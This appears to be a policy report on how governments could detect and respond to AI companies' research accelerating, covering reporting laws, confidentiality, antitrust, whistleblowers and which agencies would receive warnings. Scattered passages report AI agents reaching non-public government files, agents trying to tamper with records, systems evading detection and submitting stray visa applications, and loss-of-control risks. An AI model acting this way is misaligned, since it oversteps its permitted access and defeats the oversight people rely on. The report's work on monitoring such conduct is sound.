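The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and is no substitute for a legal duty to report. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover that a company's research had sped up, but the reported terms do not require anyone to tell the government.

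The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, can legally compel companies to hand over documents. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It could obtain internal research records if they were relevant to a case. But detecting an acceleration requires a steady supply of comparable figures, which an investigation wouldn't provide because it covers the past and eventually ends.

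The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a more lasting power. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would evaluate, among other things, whether systems might scheme against their developers or escape human control. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

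These are stronger powers than any American state has, but Kwon and Casper find a large loophole in the bill. It would ban companies from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company. The ban would therefore not affect a company that kept its best system for its own research. That company could ignore the duty to take part for years, and officials might never learn that the system existed.

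### The Medicare case

Months can pass before a government hears about something that happened inside an AI company's operations. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent reached non-public Australian government files in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI went at least a month, and perhaps two, without knowing what its agent had done. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. New York's 72-hour limit, if it had applied, would have cut the second delay to three days but would not have shortened the first, because American incident deadlines run from the moment of discovery. A company that monitors its agents badly can therefore report an incident later than one that monitors them well.

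California's 15-day deadline might not have applied even if the files had belonged to a Californian agency. The access would have been a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, or if the access had led to catastrophic harm, injury or death.

An acceleration could go unreported for even longer, because it is harder to detect. A log can show that an agent opened a file on a particular day, but METR needed eleven weeks and a lot of help to estimate Anthropic's pace. If the reporting deadline started only when a company discovered an acceleration, the company would have a reason not to look for one. A law would therefore have to require companies to measure their pace as well as report any acceleration.

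### Standard figures, or transparency alone?

Dean Ball opposes technical standards for frontier AI at present. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argues that officials could not design good rules on security, testing or explainability, and that trying would probably make companies' practices worse. He also argues that more capable AI will change which standards are possible and which are worth having. He therefore sees it as partly a strength that California and New York let companies write their own safety frameworks.

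Ball worries that nobody verifies whether companies follow these frameworks. He imagines a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts but provides no auditors to check them. Investors would learn little because they couldn't trust the accounts. He thinks something similar happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model after SB 53's transparency rules took effect. There was no trusted body to resolve ambiguities in the company's safety policy, so people argued about them on the internet.

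Ball's solution is private auditing with public oversight, as in finance. He estimates that audits cost listed companies less than 0.1 per cent of their revenue on average, based on an analysis of official filings by OpenAI's Codex. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be less than $50 million a year. An AI audit might cost more, since there are few experienced auditors and no settled methods.

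Chan and colleagues propose standardised reports that would go further than Ball's audits by requiring specific figures. A company can stop publishing voluntary figures just when they matter most, and even OpenAI wants reporting to be compulsory.

Ball's argument against telling companies how to secure or test their models is convincing. It is much weaker against requiring them to report standard figures, because his own example depends on such figures. An auditor can check Walmart's profit because American companies follow common accounting principles, which a private body writes under the supervision of a federal regulator. Without common definitions, an official could not tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI was progressing faster, even if auditors had confirmed every figure the two companies published.

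His doubts about officials do apply to the choice of figures. If a legislature had chosen in early 2025 to track the share of code written by AI, that figure would now be above 80 per cent, with little room to rise. Companies could also manipulate a figure once they knew officials were watching it, for example by moving chips from internal research to customers in the last week of each quarter. Requiring companies to report averages over the whole quarter would make this harder, but any definition will need revising before long.

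As in accounting, a private body could write the definitions and a regulator could approve them every year. California already requires its Department of Technology to review each year, starting in January 2027, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are out of date. Extending that review to a short list of research figures would be a modest change, and companies could still choose their own safeguards, the freedom Ball most wants to protect.

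The law could also require a company to warn officials as soon as its own estimate of its pace reached a fixed level, such as 1.5 times its earlier pace. Some warnings would reflect a delivery of chips or a lucky discovery, but officials could find that out by asking a few more questions. Anthropic's own estimate had reached at least 1.5 times by September 2026, so under this rule the government would have received a warning by then, before the company told investors in November that it had met its threshold.

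## Why is information withheld, and can it be shared safely?

A company that had to warn officials once its pace of progress reached 1.5 times its earlier level would still have reasons to disclose as little as possible. Competitors might copy its methods, and spies might steal them from the officials. The reported figure could move the company's share price or lead to new restrictions. Most of these problems have reasonable remedies, but fixing one can make another worse.

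### Trade secrets and recipes for going faster

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so companies are wary of being required to hand over records. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data sharing proposed in a bipartisan federal bill "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

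The usual way to share sensitive information safely is to file it confidentially, and California's public-records law already exempts the safety reports the state receives. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, suggest adding a type of contract that the Department of Homeland Security uses with private organisations. The contract can require officials to keep information secure, forbid them to pass it on, and rule out using it in antitrust cases. But the public can't check a confidential filing, and a company can call almost anything a trade secret.

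A company can also scale its figures before filing them, to hide the true numbers. In the invented example, the company's research chips grew from 100,000 to 180,000, while the chips running AI for its own staff grew from 40,000 to 120,000. The company could report its starting total as 100 and its final total as 180, with internal use rising from 40 to 120. An official would still see that internal use had taken every additional chip, without learning how many chips the company owned. But if the filing leaked, a rival that knew one of the true numbers, perhaps from a data-centre permit, could work out the others.

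Disguised figures don't answer Anthropic's main reason for redacting METR's report, which was that an explanation of the speed-up would help others to achieve it. Tiered disclosure could help here, because the size of a speed-up is much less useful to a rival than its cause:

| Who sees it | What they see | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | The acceleration factor and its margin of error | That a faster way of working exists |
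| **Officials** | Also the breakdown of chips, staff and AI use | Where the company is investing, if the data leaked |
| **A few outside examiners** | Also the methods and experiments behind the speed-up | How to copy it, if an examiner talked |

Officials in the middle tier would have to trust the examiners about what caused a doubled pace. It may fade if it came from one lucky discovery, but it may keep rising if it came from AI systems that are themselves improving. The company shouldn't decide alone which tier a fact belongs in, since it could classify an embarrassing fact as a dangerous one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is openly sceptical of Anthropic's reason for its redactions, and readers of the published report cannot prove him wrong.

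### Theft from whoever receives the data

An office that held research records from four companies would be a more attractive target for hackers than any one of those companies. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and stole company results before publication. Traders used the results to make more than $4 million. A foreign intelligence service would probably value AI research secrets far more highly.

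Secure reading rooms let outsiders examine confidential information on site, so its holder does not have to send them a full copy. In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts often inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. The Census Bureau has secure sites where approved university researchers study confidential business records. The researchers face up to five years in prison for disclosing the records, and officials check their results before release.

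If each AI company had its own reading room, though, nobody could compare the companies' records side by side. A company could also see which files an examiner opened and prepare its explanations. Visiting a room by appointment is also a poor way to follow a trend that might change within weeks.

Officials need only a dozen or so figures a month for a warning, and they can receive these without copying the underlying records. Anyone who stole the figures would learn who was ahead but not how they got there. The office receiving them would still need good security. Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted $8 million a year for an office of 15 people handling reports of dangerous AI capabilities, including $1.5 million for technology. That seems very little for a system that foreign governments would want to break into.

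### What an average hides

An industry average would be easier for companies to accept, but it can hide a local explosion. If one of four equally weighted companies triples its pace while the others don't change, the average rises to (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5, the same as if all four had sped up by half. If companies were weighted by size and the fast one had a weight of 10 per cent, the average would rise to only 1.2.

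| What companies report | If one triples its pace | If all speed up by half | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 1.5 | 1.5 | The average of the others, by subtracting their own figure |
| **Maximum** | 3 | 1.5 | That somebody has tripled its pace, but not who |
| **Spread (highest minus lowest)** | 2 | 0 | How far apart the fastest and slowest are |
| **Each company's figure, to one confidential recipient** | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | Nothing, unless the recipient leaks or visibly reacts |

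The maximum and the spread both distinguish the two cases, but measurement errors affect them more than an average. If nobody's pace had changed and each estimate had a standard error of 0.3, roughly what METR's interval for Anthropic implies, the highest of the four estimates would still be about 1.3 on average, and the spread about 0.6. A small rise in either would therefore be weak evidence of a real change.

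Publishing several of these statistics together can also reveal individual companies' figures. If rivals knew that the average was 1.5, the spread was 2 and nobody had slowed down, the only possible figures would be 3, 1, 1 and 1. They might then be able to work out from recent releases which company was the fastest.

Sending each company's figure to one confidential recipient is the best option for detecting a local explosion. The recipient would know which company to question and could publish a simple statement on whether any company was far ahead. An independent organisation could be the recipient if companies didn't trust a government office. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, or a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

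Cryptography could remove the need for a central recipient. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their own data to anyone. Employers in Boston have used it to measure the pay gap between men and women, and AI companies could use it to calculate the highest figure among them. But the method can't detect false figures, and if the highest figure reached 3, nobody would know which company to contact.

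### What can competitors tell one another?

Competition law rarely prevents a company from reporting its own figures to officials, because doing so involves no agreement with a competitor. The risk arises when companies exchange figures with each other, because they could use them to divide up a market or slow down together.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs an information exchange between Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what it covers. Members can share vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards, and threats, such as attempts to break into a model. They can also share "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm,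 including helping with weapons or cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The full agreement isn't public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

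A member could probably report that a model had become able to do research on its own, since autonomy is on the list. But a doubling in research speed doesn't fit any of the three categories well, and tracking which company is ahead isn't a permitted use. The Frontier Model Forum's earlier *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* used the broader term "capability advances". The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that information reaches the teams that can fix a problem. That makes sense for jailbreaks, but it makes the exchange unlikely to detect an intelligence explosion.

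The Forum's categories are also fairly safe under competition law. In 2014, American officials stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that discussing model capabilities, training investment and release dates carries more antitrust risk. An acceleration factor is awkward to share because it is evidence of a possible danger and also summarizes how strong a competitor is.

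Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a plan and say whether the department intends to challenge it. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing. By September Stanley Woodward, then running the division, was offering a meeting to any frontier company with a concern.

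But official approval doesn't prevent private lawsuits. That month a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Plaintiffs who win such cases can generally collect three times their losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly help companies.

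An article in Just Security argues that this uncertainty deters useful cooperation, and supports a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed in July 2026. The bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in the House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, that would let companies exchange information about defined AI security risks if they did so in good faith and only for security purposes.

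The bill would also let companies coordinate limited delays to reduce those risks. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any joint action and prove that the exemption applied. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) lists loss of control among the risks covered. A company might therefore be able to tell its rivals that research was moving too fast for humans to supervise, but sharing only a figure for the pace of research might not qualify.

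*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Schiff and Banks proposal was part of that bill. The proposal would have no effect until Congress passed the bill. ArcaMax reported that Congress has also struggled to agree on a long-term renewal of the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was the model for the bill.

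Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination could protect the leading companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for the safety talks it was holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

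The sceptics have a good point that joint delays could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. An exemption might still help companies warn one another directly. But detecting a local explosion doesn't require one, because each company can report separately to the same official, who must not pass one company's figures to another.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

A company preparing to sell shares benefits if its research looks fast. Nine days before its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Salvaggio says the offering aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The announcement disclosed a risk, but it also gave investors reason to think the company might be pulling ahead. In August, when no share sale was as close, Anthropic's public risk report had put its pace below the threshold. The change doesn't prove that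 money influenced either statement, because the company had trained newer models in between.

Investors can sue over materially false statements in a share offering, which discourages companies from fabricating claims. But once a company is listed, American law gives its forecasts considerable protection if they carry suitable warnings, so "we expect our pace to double" carries less legal risk than "our pace has doubled".

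Securities rules can also make companies cautious about sharing. A listed company that privately tells analysts or shareholders something important generally has to tell the public too. It can still inform a regulator, or an examiner who has agreed to keep the information confidential, but neither may trade on what they learn.

Companies have an incentive to understate a figure when a high one would trigger new duties. If the duties begin at a factor of 2, a company has a reason to prefer the method of calculation that gives 1.97. One remedy is to require the same calculation for investors and regulators, so that a company can't show a high figure to one and a low figure to the other. But the wish to impress investors won't always balance the fear of regulation, since the wish is probably stronger just before a share sale and the fear is probably stronger when officials are considering a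 pause.

It would also help to apply the duty when the upper end of the margin of error reaches the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would not trigger a duty set at 2, but the upper end of its margin, 2.8, would. The company could then avoid the duty only by showing more precisely that its pace was lower, which would give it a reason to measure well. However, this rule would cause more false alarms. An outsider should calculate the margin, since a company might claim more precision than it had.

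Another approach is to separate reporting from punishment. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI companies will share less if taking part in an information exchange exposes them to reporting duties.

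Removing the names wouldn't work for AI companies, because officials need to know which company has sped up. But the first response to a high figure could be mild, such as more questions and more frequent measurement. A company that expected an immediate pause would have a much stronger reason to report a lower figure, such as 1.97.

### What employees can report

If a company understated its pace, some of its employees would probably know. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

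This Californian whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who saw the research payroll shrink while spending on chips tripled would not be covered. Other Californian law protects people who report illegal conduct, but speeding up research is not illegal. Even a safety researcher might struggle to show that a doubling in the pace of research posed a specific danger.

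The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from developing or using AI, and of security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Employers could not make people sign away these rights. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

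Employees may already have a better way to report what they know if their company has misled investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, and it forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the SEC. This would cover an employee who showed that a company had given shareholders a false figure, but not one whose company hadn't told shareholders anything false.

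A whistleblower usually sees only part of a company, so one engineer probably couldn't give a reliable figure for how fast the company is progressing. But an engineer could tell officials that a model exists or that a report left out a team, and officials would then know what to ask.

### Staff privacy and metrics that become targets

Software that records how researchers spend their time also records when they are slow, distracted or looking for another job. A company can reduce the intrusion by deleting individual records quickly and reporting only on groups of, say, ten or more. But the group that decides on major training runs may have fewer than ten people, and how it uses AI is among the most important things to know.

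Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that people would not accept being monitored continuously, but that monitoring AI agents this way is feasible. As agents take over more of the work, a company could learn more from their activity and watch its staff less. It would still have to survey staff about how they made major decisions, but an outside body could run the survey so that managers never saw individual answers.

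When a metric has consequences, people also have a reason to change the number without changing what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that some services had altered their recorded response times.

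Officials can make falsification harder by choosing records that a company needs for its own business. A company that falsified its chip-scheduling data, for example, would have trouble running its experiments. Collecting several related figures also helps, because a false one may not match the others. Officials will eventually have to replace some metrics, which interrupts the trend they are trying to follow. They could collect the old and new metrics together for two or three quarters, though that might be too long if the acceleration is fast.

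### When AI systems keep the records

AI systems increasingly do the research and produce the records that reports depend on. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But the same model might run an experiment, log it, classify it and draft the summary for officials, so a mistake at one stage could pass through every later stage.

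A model could misclassify some of the agents' work by mistake, making the company look less automated than it is every month. People might not notice because the figures would be consistent. A model could also tamper with the record, as agents tried to do in the Hugging Face attack. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that counts of how often AI systems subvert research could be far too low because the systems may evade detection, and that a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

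Some of the figures should therefore come from sources that the agents can't edit, such as electricity meters, invoices, and copies of logs in storage where entries can be added but not changed. If agents had used a tenth of the research chips according to the AI-written account but a third according to the scheduling records, somebody would have to explain the difference. These sources show how much computing took place, but not what it achieved.

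People would have to check the rest by sampling. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance. Even a large sample is useful only if the checkers can still recognise an error.

A model from a different developer could check more entries than people can, and it might catch mistakes specific to the first model. But models trained in similar ways may miss the same mistakes. A company would also be reluctant to send its research records to a competitor's servers, so an outside examiner would probably have to run an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

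## Who in government would receive a warning, and what could they do?

Suppose METR's team at Anthropic found that the company's research speed had doubled again within a few weeks, and Anthropic agreed that officials should know. In late 2026, no American agency was specifically responsible for receiving that news. The officials best able to understand it have little power over a company, and the powerful ones have little experience measuring AI research.

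### Six possible recipients

The Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, would probably understand the warning better than any other American agency. It tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but it can't demand a company's records or order a company to change anything.

CAISI is also small for the job. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had already proposed a staff of 184 when it called for at least $84 million a year in August 2026. It thinks managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. The institute cares even more that CAISI has a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Otherwise a warning might have to pass through the standards agency that houses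 CAISI and then its parent department before reaching anyone who could act.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026, is much closer to power. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry.

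*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. Faster research would have to count as one of those other issues. The force's first case concerned Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says that officials immediately told the company to help those affected, patch systems and prevent it from happening again. Faster research would be harder to deal with, because there might be no victim to help and nothing to patch.

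The force may also be temporary. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Wiles will decide whether to extend the force or give its work to another body, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*. A review of that length would be too slow for an emergency. If one began on the day the pace of research doubled in Chan and colleagues' example, research would be moving at more than three times its original pace by the time the review ended.

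The force can't compel companies to hand over information, but Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. A series of such orders could get comparable figures from every American frontier developer. But the commission's studies often take years, and it would need experts to interpret the answers as they arrived.

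The intelligence agencies might know whether foreign spies were trying to steal the faster model, or whether a foreign company was accelerating too. American law restricts their spying on American companies, so they would normally learn of an acceleration in California only if somebody told them. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' summaries of internal risks, but it mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

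The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests unreleased models, so it might notice if one company's models were arriving faster or improving in larger steps. But it depends on companies' cooperation and can only advise ministers.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the six. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, including academics, who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. However, these powers may not cover a model that stays inside an American company. The office can withdraw a model from the European market, but that wouldn't stop its developer from using it for research in San Francisco.

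| Recipient | Can it compel information? | Could its staff interpret the warning? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI** | No | Yes | Advise other officials |
| **US intelligence agencies** | Rarely, from American companies | Partly | Counter foreign spies; brief the president |
| **Super Intelligence Force** | Only through its members' agencies | Only with help | Take the matter to the president |
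| **California's Office of Emergency Services** | It receives reports the law requires | Only with help | Coordinate an emergency response; the attorney general can sue |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | No | Yes | Advise ministers |
| **EU AI Office** | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model | Yes | Require safeguards, restrict sales, impose fines |

In the United States, a warning would have to go to at least CAISI, which could assess it, and the Super Intelligence Force, which could take the result to the president. It would take almost no effort for them to agree on who calls whom, and this would be much easier to do before a warning arrived.

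### From dangerous capabilities to a dangerous pace

In 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues designed an early-warning system for the Federation of American Scientists. It covers dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and has three roles. Finders, who can be company staff, government testers or independent researchers, discover the capability. A coordinator collects their reports, decides which are urgent and sends them to the right people. Defenders then reduce the threat, for instance by restricting access to the model or preparing countermeasures.

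The design borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. Here, defenders would hear of a dangerous capability before the public did. Each type of threat would have its own working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. The Department of Energy, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the decision would go to the president and the National Security Council.

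Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted the coordinator to be part of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, because companies were already sending it reports under President Biden's executive order. That order has since been revoked, so CAISI now looks like a better choice. The memo noted that companies might be more comfortable reporting to CAISI's predecessor because it was not a regulator.

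The coordinator would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, and at first most would come from five to ten companies. At 1,000 reports a year, a staff of 15 could spend only a few days of one person's time on each. That might be enough to forward a test result to the right agency, but not to check an estimate like METR's.

A warning that AI progress has sped up would also have to come from people who see a company's records over many months, such as its own staff, embedded evaluators or auditors. An independent researcher can discover a dangerous capability by testing a public model, but no test of a single model can show that progress has sped up.

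The coordinator would receive fewer reports, only 48 a year if four companies reported monthly, but each would take more work. A factor of 1.9 is hard to interpret without the same company's earlier figures and the other companies' current ones, so the coordinator would have to keep a record for each company. Kraprayoon and colleagues describe their initial system as a "fire alarm", best at catching large, sudden jumps, which could later become continuous monitoring. Detecting an acceleration would require continuous monitoring from the start, because there might never be a single jump large enough to report.

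It is less clear who the defenders would be. Health officials can prepare vaccines against a virus, but faster research has no comparable countermeasure. Somebody would have to deal with the company itself, which the 2024 design doesn't cover because it places no restrictions on how companies work. The agencies responsible for cyberattacks or biological threats would need to know that they might have three months to prepare instead of a year. The warning wouldn't have to name the company that prompted it.

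The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, comes closer to covering an acceleration. It would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This wording, as quoted by the Institute for Progress, describes what a model can do rather than how fast research is going. A company might also argue that the bill doesn't cover a model that speeds up research only when its researchers tell it to.

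### How strongly should officials respond?

Chan and colleagues propose measures ranging from standard reports to pausing particular research in a data centre, but they don't set out an order for using them. The chance of a false alarm is a good reason to begin with the mildest measures.

Suppose four companies report their pace every month, none of them has sped up, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If a factor of 1.5 triggers a warning, about 5 per cent of the reports will trigger one by chance, or two to three a year. A threshold of 2 would cut this to about one false alarm in 50 years, but it would delay the warning by about three months in Chan and colleagues' example. These false-alarm rates assume that each month's error is independent. In reality, one overrated model could set off several alarms in a row.

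Two or three false alarms a year are acceptable if officials respond by asking questions, but not if they respond by stopping research. The lower threshold therefore works only with a graded response, such as this one:

| Response | Evidence needed | Legal authority | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closer reporting** | One estimate above 1.5 | Federal Trade Commission orders; EU information requests | Some staff time; more secrets that could leak |
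| **Independent verification** | The rise continues, or chips don't explain it | EU evaluations; the company's consent in the US | Weeks of experts' time |
| **Conditions on wider internal use** | Examiners confirm the rise and find weak oversight | EU powers, if they apply; no clear federal power in the US | Delayed research |
| **Pausing specific workloads** | The company can't supervise research that is still accelerating | No clear power in the US without a new law | A lost lead; delayed benefits |
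| **Using emergency plans** | Serious harm is likely or has begun | Existing emergency powers, depending on the harm | Public alarm; wasted resources |

The first two steps would resolve most false alarms. Weekly figures and a breakdown of research chips might explain the rise. If not, examiners could look at the underlying records, and a team already embedded in the company could do this fastest.

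Conditions on internal use would apply when a company wanted to give more staff access to a research system, or give the system more chips or authority. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring reliable monitoring of automated research or limiting how far capabilities may rise within a set period. A company might also have to run some systems on networks with no outside connection, to stop them escaping or sending out secrets. The American government has no clear power to impose such conditions across the industry. It buys a lot of AI and could write them into its contracts, but that wouldn't bind a company that didn't want its business.

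Chan and colleagues want governments to work out in advance, with AI companies and data-centre operators, how to pause a particular workload. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, most of the affected computing power moved to other models, which suggests that a targeted pause doesn't have to leave many chips idle. But a company with a four-month lead would lose a quarter of it in a one-month pause if its rivals continued, and it would have a strong incentive to move the same research to other chips.

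The Institute for Progress would prefer companies to redirect resources. If a company's automated research crossed an agreed threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, making AI safer or helping society withstand new threats. A false alarm would then cost the company less, because it could keep earning money. The institute wants CAISI to write guidelines for this with the companies, but doesn't think current automation justifies using them. Officials and companies would have to agree on what counts as safety research, since better methods of controlling AI agents can also make the agents more useful for speeding up research.

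Emergency plans come last in the table because officials would use them last, although they have to write them before anything else. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing for sudden job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that perform well across a range of possible developments. Emergency planning fits that description because, if a plan is never used, officials lose little more than the time they spent writing it.

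### What war games have found

Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. One existing game is Intelligence Rising, in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies as AI advances. Its facilitators observed 43 games over four years and reported that races between players tended to be destabilising, governments and companies struggled to reconcile their interests, and players often made international agreements that proved fragile. They also found that cybersecurity was important throughout and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

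These findings suggest that a warning could fail even if everybody understood it, because a company and a government might want different things. However, the evidence is limited because the designers chose how AI would advance, and the facilitators reported patterns they noticed without running a controlled experiment.

A game about early warning could be much simpler. Officials would receive invented monthly figures from four companies, one of which might be accelerating, and decide each month whether to ask questions, send examiners or do nothing. Researchers could run the game many times to measure how often officials missed an acceleration or reacted when there was none, and to test whether a table of agreed responses helped.

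### What companies should get back

Companies will be more willing to report to the government if they get something useful in return. Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, said that companies that share information with government sometimes never hear how officials used it or whether it was valuable. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*, she says regular feedback is very important for building trust with Australian industry. Her government has also worked on legislation to ensure that officials use shared information only for security. This is one official's account of her own programme, but the complaint about feedback is believable.

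An information-sharing programme can lose much of its data when one partner leaves. The number of cyber threat indicators shared through one American programme fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed this mainly to one federal agency that had stopped contributing. A system that relied on four or five AI companies would be at least as fragile, and the company that left might be the one whose research was accelerating.

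Officials could reply to each report within a few days, saying whether the figures were clear and what they had done with them. They would have to be careful about comparing companies, because telling one that nobody else had sped up would also reveal that it was pulling ahead of its competitors.

Threat intelligence is probably the most valuable thing the government could offer. A June 2026 national security memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum also calls for the FBI and the offices of the intelligence and cyber directors to form "deep, proactive" partnerships with the industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

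The Institute for Progress suggests that agencies could track foreign attempts to steal AI research, help companies restrict who sees each secret, and plan operations to mislead spies. A company would need this help most when its research was accelerating, because its methods would then be worth more to a thief. If a company reported a high figure, officials could therefore offer security help along with their questions, which would give the company one reason to be glad it had reported.

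Officials would also have to tell companies about threats they were not yet certain of. David Imbordino, who directs cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, told the same conference as Crowe that because attacks now happen so quickly, government should share as much as it can, even when it is less confident, and let companies build on it. Companies would get more false alarms, as officials would from the companies' figures.

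### Could officials misuse what they learn?

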